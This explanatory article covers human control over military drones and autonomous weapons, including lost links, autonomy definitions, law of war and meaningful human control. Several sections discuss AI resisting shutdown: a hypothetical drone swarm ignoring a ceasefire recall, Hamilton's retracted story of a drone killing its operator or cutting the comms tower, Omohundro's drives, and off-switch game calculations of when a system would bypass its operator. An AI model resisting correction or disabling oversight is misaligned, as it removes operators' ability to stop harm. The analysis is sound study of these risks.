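# Human control over military drones and autonomous weapons, and the risk of losing it

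## How drones are controlled and how control can be lost

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that armed forces use to watch an enemy, move supplies and attack. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, they now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A person steers most drones from a distance over a radio link. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. Some drones fit this definition but most do not, and some weapons that fit it, such as certain ships' guns, are not drones.

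Many governments, the Red Cross and some AI companies say that people must keep control over military drones and autonomous weapons. They worry partly about loss of control, which happens when the people responsible for a weapon can no longer direct, limit or stop what it does. Following a single strike helps show where this can happen.

### The steps of a strike

American air forces divide an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Members of the U.S. Air Force call this sequence the "kill chain", according to its *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Suppose the target is a rocket launcher hidden at the edge of a wood.

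A surveillance drone's camera picks up a shape under the trees. A soldier watching the video may notice it, or recognition software may draw a box around it on the screen. CSIS reports that such software is already routine in Ukraine. The unit then fixes the target, which means determining where and what it is. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification at this step for unplanned targets. The U.S. Air Force describes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends to do. Cameras, intercepted signals and friend-or-foe transponders can all help identify it. A person or a tracking program then keeps the target in view if it moves.

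Selection and approval happen in the target step. Someone chooses this launcher for attack, matches a weapon to it and checks that the strike still serves the commander's aims, that the location is accurate, that the rules of engagement allow the strike and that it will not disrupt friendly operations. The authority to fire normally passes down to the weapon's operator for planned strikes, while the overall commander decides who holds it for unplanned ones. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing the daily order for planned air missions, but an unplanned target may leave only minutes for the whole sequence. The Air Force advises commanders to run the steps at the same time, and under this time pressure the check before firing is the easiest part to shorten.

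To engage, a pilot flies an explosive drone into the launcher, perhaps with terminal guidance, which is software that steers the last part of the flight. Another drone then films the launcher, and an analyst or a program judges whether the attack worked. CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone hitting one target: a pilot for each drone in the group, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies want software to do more of the work partly because drones need this many people and partly because they depend on a radio link.

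### The control link and what happens when it breaks

A drone's operator sits at a ground control station. An uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink returns video and the state of its systems. CFI Notebook, a pilot-training site, counts the failure of either as a "lost link". Large drones have often needed two crews. For the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, a team near the runway used to handle takeoff and landing, while a second crew at a distant station flew the mission. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a newer arrangement in which the autopilot takes off and lands while a crew monitors safety by satellite.

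Interference, faulty equipment, hills or distance can break the link between a drone and its operator. The aircraft then follows instructions that people stored in it beforehand. A small drone may hover, land or fly back to its starting point. A larger one typically flies to a holding point, circles there in case contact returns, and then goes on to a landing site or a place where it can crash without hurting anyone. Manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict where a drone will go, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*.

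Two Reaper accidents show what losing the link looks like to the crew on the ground. In one, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the station lost its uplink three seconds after the aircraft touched down. The crew heard a loud beep, saw a red warning and watched the camera switch from daylight to infrared, while the aircraft's "high speed lost link logic" began to set the engine automatically. In the other, according to a U.S. Department of Defense accident report, the crew had taken over the aircraft for landing and tried to send it an updated "emergency mission", the stored plan it follows if the link is lost. The pilot then switched off the modem that connected the aircraft to the distant crew. On final approach, the station lost the downlink because another Reaper was transmitting at high power on the ground nearby, and the landing Reaper crashed.

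Cheaper drones have fewer backups if they lose the link to their operator. According to CSIS, most systems now in use crash or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the link. An army that expects heavy jamming, which drowns out radio signals, therefore has a strong incentive to let drones finish their missions without an operator. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which parts of the mission it carries out on its own.

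### Degrees of autonomy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines three categories that are also useful outside the United States. A remotely operated platform is one that an operator actively controls without being on board. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

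The middle category is broad. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide itself to impact, provided that a person chose the specific target or group of targets. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a drone sent to search a district for any tank of a certain model and attack whichever it finds would be autonomous. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, and the Department still treats these as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The same missile could therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending partly on how crews use it.

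The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, draws a similar boundary. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensors detect something matching a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user chooses the profile and the area but will probably not know which object will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where. Such a weapon does not need AI. The ICRC's definition covers mines, which the American directive excludes, as well as some loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target) and the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

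Navigating by itself does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. A Reaper that lands on autopilot does not choose whom to attack, and neither does a quadcopter that flies home after losing its link or a drone that crosses the front without satellite navigation and then waits for its pilot to pick a target. The ICRC also does not count software that only "locks on" to a target defined beforehand. A mine cannot move, but it meets the ICRC's test for an autonomous weapon because the person or vehicle that triggers it determines where force is applied.

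The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed. CSIS argues that it should cover the command software that assigns targets to many drones, since that software may soon both select and engage targets. The ICRC excludes decision-support systems, which are programs that propose targets or actions to people, and treats them separately. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the American terms rather than replacing them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days.

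### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's role rather than the machine's abilities. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. It has a human on the loop if it can attack without approval but a person watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time.

A person watching a weapon on a screen is on the loop only if they also have a chance to intervene. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A sailor supervising a gun that fires at incoming missiles can meet that test on a calm day, when there is time to cancel a mistaken engagement. If the gun fires within a second of detecting something, or if the cable to the console fails, the sailor is out of the loop. A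 remote operator who has launched an autonomous drone is no longer on the loop once an enemy jams the link, unless the drone breaks off the attack by itself.

According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armies generally aim these weapons at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Mines are the major exception. American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, for which Bloomberg News reviewed the doctrine. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. States and campaigners disagree about what human role is enough, and standards such as "meaningful human control"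 compete with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians and fighters who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. These duties bind people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can judge the scene moments before firing. On the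 ICRC's reading, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. Lawyers differ over when such an attack begins, but the practical difficulty is the same either way, because a soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon was activated may have surrendered by the time it strikes.

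### Four routes to lost control

The simplest way to lose control is through a malfunction or a misidentification. For example, a loitering munition searching for the outline and heat of a rocket launcher might dive on a farmer's lorry that matches the profile because it is loaded with drainage pipes and warm from a long drive. Even if the software ran exactly as written, this would be an unintended engagement, an attack on something that neither the commander nor the operator meant to hit.

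An enemy can also capture or deceive the weapon. For example, it can broadcast false navigation signals, a technique known as spoofing. A drone that has lost its link and is flying home may then miscalculate its position and land on an enemy airfield. Because the enemy causes this kind of failure deliberately, it will look for another weakness once the first is repaired. This is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

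Control can also be lost in a third way, when the equipment works but human supervision exists only in form. For example, an officer may have to approve every target that a decision-support system proposes, and during a heavy attack the proposals arrive every ten seconds. She sees a small image and a confidence score, and she has never known the program to be wrong. In half an hour she approves nearly all of the 180 proposed strikes. She is formally in the loop but has no real opportunity to refuse. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

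Finally, a system might pursue its objective against its operators' wishes. Suppose a commander instructs the software running a group of drones to keep an air-defence site out of action until midnight. The software has learned in training to maximise the time the site stays out of action. At ten a ceasefire begins and the operator sends a recall. The software classes the recall as an obstacle to its objective, stops accepting messages and continues the attack. A working abort command would have been enough in the lorry example, but here it fails because the system resists it. Only this fourth route resembles Skynet, the military network in the Terminator films that turns on humanity when people try to switch it off.

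Official lists of dangers concentrate on the first three routes. The U.S. Department of Defense lists causes of failure that include human error, poor human-machine interaction, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list is open-ended but does not include systems that resist their operators. The Department separately requires tests for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways.

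It can be difficult to tell how control was lost in a real incident. A drone that does not respond to a recall may have a broken receiver, or an enemy may be jamming it, and the ground station receives no reply in either case. On 4 September 2017, the satellite link to an American Predator drone failed during a combat mission and the crew never regained contact. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* that investigators could not determine what had broken the link.

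## The rogue-weapon scenario: its origin, its logic and its influence

The popular picture of a weapon that turns on its own side comes mostly from cinema. *WarGames* (1983) showed a military computer bringing the world close to nuclear war. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet runs American defences and treats humanity as a threat. The 1991 sequel added a human attempt to switch it off.

Military officers also used the film's name as shorthand. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator Conundrum", asking what happens when artificial intelligence controls something that can kill, and how anyone would know "what is in the vehicle's mind". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* recalled his remarks in June 2023, when a colonel's story about such a drone had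 briefly seemed to be a real case of what the film depicts.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's own account of the event, put his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

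Hamilton reportedly described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. In training, the drone had earned points for destroying sites. When the operator sometimes refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton presented the test as something his own side had done, saying, "We were training it in simulation".

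The claim stood for about a week in specialist circles and less than a day in the general press. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* lists the time of each correction. At 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that no real person had died. At 12:55 a.m. the next day, it added that the Air Force denied running such a simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, had first given the denial to Business Insider (2023) and suggested that reporters had taken an anecdote out of context. At 7:30 a.m., Vice added that Hamilton had withdrawn the claim.

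Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. But in the statement reprinted in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), he still called the outcome plausible and said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

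Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not find out who devised the thought experiment, or independently check which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run. The War Zone questioned whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton was the only source for the test, and he retracted the claim. That leaves an experienced test pilot's opinion that a drone could behave like this, which needs an argument to support it.

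### What the story needs in order to work

If the drone may fire only after it receives a "yes", it gains nothing by killing the operator or wrecking the tower, because either act stops approvals from reaching it. These attacks help only if the drone may fire unless it receives a "no", or if it can bypass the approval step. The War Zone asked whether, if the drone needed human input before every strike, its designers had allowed it to rewrite its own rules. It also asked why they would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks altogether.

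The drone must also have some way to discover that attacking its operator raises its score. Under reinforcement learning, the method that the story implies, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to repeat the actions that raised it. Such a program could learn to attack its operator, without resentment or any idea of what an operator is, if the simulation contained an operator it could hit, if it did so at least once by chance, and if its score then rose.

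Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write American policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar distinction in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). He said that programs trained this way often do surprising things, but usually because they follow instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, and rarely because they reach some higher understanding and turn on their controller. His favourite example is a program that played Tetris badly but learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

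### Shutdown as an obstacle

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), makes a more general argument that does not depend on a lucky discovery during training. The argument concerns a system that predicts the effects of its actions and picks whichever action best serves its objective. The people who wrote the objective have left something out, as people usually do, and at some point they dislike what the system is doing and try to shut it down. If the system can predict the effects of its own shutdown, it will predict that almost nothing more of the objective gets done afterwards. Any action that uses few resources and keeps the system running will therefore score higher than letting people shut it down.

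Omohundro's example was a chess robot. When he presented the paper in March 2008, another speaker had just discussed the ethics of military robots and joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would resist shutdown, because it can't play chess when it is off. He also doubted that forbidding particular actions would help, since a sufficiently capable system would treat each barrier as a problem to solve. Hamilton's scenario illustrates this, because the trainers taught the drone not to kill its operator and it destroyed the communication tower instead.

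Greater intelligence would not automatically correct the objective. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. On that view, a very capable targeting system could understand that its commanders want a ceasefire and still have an objective that counts only destroyed radars.

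Omohundro defined these "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and designers can try to counteract them in several ways. They can set the objective to expire at a fixed time. They can leave the off switch out of the system's model of the world, although this works only while the model stays that narrow. They can have the switch cut power to the weapon through a circuit that the software cannot reach. Or they can try to make the system treat an order to stop as useful information about its objective.

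### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed that last idea mathematically. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. It does not know U and has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. By assumption, the robot's goal is whatever is best for the human.

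As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot is the software of an armed drone and the action is a strike on a vehicle. The strike is worth +10 if the vehicle is a rocket launcher and −20 if it is a farmer's lorry. The software puts the probability of a launcher at 60 percent and of a lorry at 40 percent. Striking at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the operator never errs, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the operator will allow the strike only if the vehicle is a launcher. Waiting has the highest value of the three, so a drone built to serve its operator would wait.

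This holds in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. They prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. In the example Δ is 6. The proof closely parallels a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the operator's "no".

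The result weakens once the human makes mistakes. Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no, and the software is now 95 percent sure that the vehicle is a launcher. Striking at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. Waiting is worth less because the operator would still catch most of the rare mistakes but would also block a fifth of the good strikes.

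| Probability that the strike is good | Strike at once | Switch off | Wait, operator never errs | Wait, operator errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

At 60 percent confidence, waiting remains the best choice until the operator errs about 43 percent of the time. At 95 percent, an error rate just under 10 percent is enough to make striking at once the better option. The danger therefore arises when a drone's confidence is high and its operator is tired or badly informed, especially if that confidence is misplaced, because the drone would then bypass its operator in the cases where the operator was most useful.

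The flat 20 percent error rate is harsher than the assumption in the original paper, where the human errs mainly when little is at stake. When the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C). The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's permission tracks the true value of the action. The second grows with the strength of the robot's own preference and with the probability, Pr(C), that the human will overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve as unrealistic and shows that, for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

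There are good reasons for a machine to ignore some people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. An army would not want a drone to treat its commander like the toddler, but in their model the two cases differ only in the values of the parameters.

The result depends on several assumptions. The game has a single round, the human has some idea of what the robot is about to do, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn about the target in another way, according to the paper, it might have an incentive to disable the switch and look for itself before deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the case in which the human and the machine cannot see everything, as is normal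 for a drone crew with a poor video link. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot uncertain about everything. Past a certain point, a more uncertain robot defers more and accomplishes less, and the loss gets steeper as the number of possible actions grows.

The largest assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot is trying to serve the human. Hamilton's imaginary drone earned points for destroying missile sites whatever the operator wanted, so a veto gave it no information about the value of the strike and only left it with fewer points. The game describes a way to build machines that would accept correction, but it doesn't show that machines built in the usual way, around a fixed score, would do so.

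### Accidents without a motive

People can lose control of weapons on a large scale even if no machine resists them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and the systems are "tightly coupled", so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

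A drone group could fail like this through small, sensible decisions. For example, a technician might raise the quality of the video feed to help operators identify targets. The video would then fill the radio channel and delay recall messages by half a minute. The same week, a software update might shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it to twenty seconds. Each change would pass its own test, but together they would leave operators unable to call off a strike, and nobody would discover the problem until an operator tried to call one off.

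Other scholars answer that organisations can run dangerous technology safely for decades. According to high-reliability theory, as summarised in *Machine Failing* (2024), they do so through habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, learning from every failure, and shifting authority up or down as the situation requires. The usual examples are the U.S. Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines, and some scholars have proposed the same model for managing autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories are too narrow for military systems that depend heavily on software, and focuses on flaws in how armed forces buy and develop that software.

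The naval record shows that people can operate complex technology safely. But carrier crews train for years on equipment that changes slowly, and mostly without an enemy interfering. A front-line unit flying cheap drones under constant jamming, with frequent software changes, has few of the conditions that made the carriers safe.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applied Perrow's argument to weapons. He set aside law and ethics, assumed that the weapon works properly under most conditions, and asked how much damage it could do after a failure before a person could correct it. The answer depends on how dangerous the task is, where the weapon operates, and how long it runs before the failure is corrected. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each engagement and waits for a person, which limits the damage. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets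 until it runs out of ammunition, and so might every other weapon with the same software.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army has 200 autonomous drones in the air, all running the same flawed software. Each drone makes one engagement every 10 minutes, and the flaw makes 5 percent of engagements wrong. Operators take 20 minutes to notice the pattern, work out what is happening and stop the drones. In that time each drone makes two engagements, for a total of 400, of which 5 percent, or 20, are wrongful strikes. If the operators could stop the drones after 2 minutes, the expected number of wrongful strikes would be 2. If the enemy jammed the recall signal and the drones continued for 2 hours, it would be 120.

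An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors happen all at once. Two hundred human pilots who each make occasional mistakes will usually make different ones at different times, but copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same day, for instance when rain changes how warm vehicles look to a heat sensor. A 5 percent error rate might mean about 20 wrongful strikes every day, or none on nineteen days and 400 on the twentieth. An army that tested the drones on a few dry days could miss the second pattern.

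Scharre calls the worst military outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. The cause could be a software error, an unexpected feature of the surroundings, a hacker, or an enemy who has learned to manipulate the weapons' behaviour. The weapons are harder to stop if nobody is next to them. The crews of the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft, could reach their equipment and disable it, according to Defense One (2015). A software "kill switch" for distant drones works only while the radio link survives and the software still responds to commands.

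Testing, training and better design all reduce these risks, and Scharre recommended all three. But he argued that they could not eliminate the risks, because a complex system has too many possible interactions, both internally and with its surroundings, to test them all. He preferred to combine automation with a person who can act as a fail-safe, and to accept some loss of speed.

### Flash war

Speed is a greater danger when both sides use automated systems. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered, as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another. Writers on autonomous weapons call the military equivalent a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate by responding to each other faster than commanders can follow.

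In a hypothetical case, two navies are patrolling a disputed strait with armed drone boats during a tense week. One navy has programmed its boats to switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within five kilometres. The other has programmed its boats to approach any vessel that switches on a targeting radar, ready to disable it, and to fire if a second radar comes on. A current carries one boat across the five-kilometre line. A radar comes on, the other side's boats turn towards it, more radars come on in response, and within a minute a boat fires the first missile. Every boat has done what it was programmed to do. Each navy tested its own rules carefully, but neither could test them against the other's, which were secret.

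The military case looks worse than the stock market in two respects. An exchange can suspend trading and cancel some trades, but two hostile navies have no common authority to call a halt, and nobody can cancel a missile that has hit. The comparison is too gloomy in another respect, because traders automated almost everything to profit from speed, while governments have strong reasons to keep the decision to start a war slow. No documented war has begun in this way. How likely one is depends mainly on whether governments decide to let machines fire first in a crisis, rather than on the software.

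### How seriously to take the rogue weapon

Many specialists think that Skynet gets far too much attention. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, found that most of the common fears about military AI do not match the technology or the way armed forces use weapons. People plan a missile's mission, choose the area, load the weapon and review the results. CNA called the fears "not spurious" but judged the risk to civilians and friendly troops to be low. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that Hamilton's scenario could not have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught it.

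A stronger, philosophical version of the objection appears in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University. The post argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the set of options its designers gave it. A chess program searches among chess moves, and preventing someone from pulling the plug is not a chess move, so extra computing power will never lead the program to it. On this argument, Omohundro's robot is impossible by definition.

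The objection fits most drones now flying. Terminal guidance software typically just keeps a patch of the camera image centred while the drone dives. It has no representation of a pilot, so it cannot plan to remove one. But the Utrecht post makes an exception for systems with a wider set of options. According to the post, if someone taught chess to an armed drone that could already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when the drone killed its opponent. Whether the objection applies to a particular weapon therefore depends on which actions its software can choose among. Software that directs many drones may decide where they fly, when they transmit and what they jam, and its options could then include cutting off its own operators. General-purpose AI models have a still wider range of options, and researchers now test directly whether such models obey instructions to shut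 down.

Critics also complain that the film image of AI distracts people from ordinary failures. Someone who expects a killer robot may not worry about a recall message that arrives half a minute late. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, was glad that officers like Hamilton were worrying about the problem but feared that his story had been swept up in science fiction. Shanahan thought the correction changed few minds among people who already distrusted the military, and that they concluded the events "could have happened". Eddins, who interviewed Hamilton for the Air Force podcast *At Altitude*, complained that films and social media show AI either as a replica human that turns violently on its makers or as an all-powerful tyrant.

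Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 ran the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, took the opposite view. He told DefenseScoop that thinking through hypothetical failures before anyone runs a simulation is a sign of taking safety seriously. Scharre agreed that the scenario was a good thought experiment, since systems sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't expect.

For the drones now in service, the critics make the stronger case that misidentification and lost links should take priority, because both can happen with existing technology. They are less convincing when they treat the rogue weapon as a separate subject, because engineers must decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, and that decision affects both lost links and the rogue weapon. If a drone is programmed to break off its attack when contact fails, destroying the communication tower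 would not help it complete the attack, and it would also stop if its receiver broke. But an enemy could stop it too by jamming the signal, so armies may prefer the rule on which Hamilton's story depends, under which a drone continues its attack after losing contact.

### What surveys find

Most people dislike the idea of autonomous weapons, though not necessarily because they fear the weapons would go rogue. In late 2020, in a survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. It explained that these differ from present-day drones, whose targets humans select. Some 61 percent of respondents were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. About two-thirds of the opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should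 not be allowed to kill, an objection that would apply even if the weapons never malfunctioned.

The Ipsos question gave no reason why an army might want these weapons, and people answer differently when given one. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz, then an academic, ran two survey experiments with American respondents. They were more likely to support developing autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to see them used when this would protect American troops. Campaigners sometimes cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war. Horowitz's results suggest that such opposition could shrink quickly in a real conflict.

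Young and Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation does not establish that the films caused the opposition, because people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

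## What meaningful human control requires

Since 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons and many governments have said that soldiers who use these weapons must keep "meaningful human control" over them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest that the phrase caught on because it is easy to understand, is vague enough to keep diplomats talking, and leaves open where automation ends and autonomy begins. Because it is vague, two governments can endorse the phrase and still disagree about almost every weapon.

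### The origin of the phrase

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But according to doctrine his ministry had published two years earlier, an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor would be "only a small technical step" from one that fires based on its own sensors. Under the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire this way would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed principles such as distinction and proportionality.

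The British group Article 36, which works on legal limits to weapons, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a promise of "human control" rules out very little, because a person always sets some of the parameters of a mission. It called for meaningful control and named three requirements. The people who plan and operate an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

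Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. It accepted that one attack may include several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Others soon stopped requiring control over each attack. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase could now mean control over whole weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. An army that has tested a weapon and decided when to launch it may have control over the weapon, even if nobody has considered the particular strike that kills someone. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 also warned that if governments interpreted the word "attack" ever more broadly, they would dilute human legal judgment until it meant nothing.

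*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) reduces meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. The overloaded officer described earlier has to act to give each approval but lacks the information to refuse.

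### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is a slogan, and engineers cannot easily design a weapon to meet it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply a theory of such control, starting from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone acting out of a phobia causes their own behaviour but does not control it in the way responsibility requires, because even a strong reason to act differently would not have changed what they did. From this idea the paper derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

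Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of their conditions for meaningful human control "tracking". The weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is how the weapon would have behaved if those reasons or facts had been different. Suppose a drone strikes a house that holds only enemy fighters. If children had been inside, and the commander would then have wanted to call off the strike, would the drone have held back? A good record does not prove that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

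The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but chose to drink before driving.

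A weapon can meet either condition without the other. Suppose an officer has a munition that finds and attacks tanks by their shape and heat. She wants it to spare tractors, but she knows from the test report that after dusk it cannot tell a tank from a tractor with its engine running. Short of time, she launches it at dusk anyway and accepts that she will have to answer for what it hits. This meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. Suppose instead that her munition reliably spares tractors in all the conditions where she uses it. Its engineers understand it thoroughly but regard its use as the army's business. The officer accepts responsibility but has had only an hour's training and does not know how the munition chooses its targets. Tracking now holds, but tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den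 Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be unlawful. Under this theory, a commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot comply with the law of war has meaningful control of it, which is why a court could convict her. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a weapon should track and how reliably it must do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers depend on the setting, but a weapons engineer would still need someone to set the required reliability.

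### The responsibility gap

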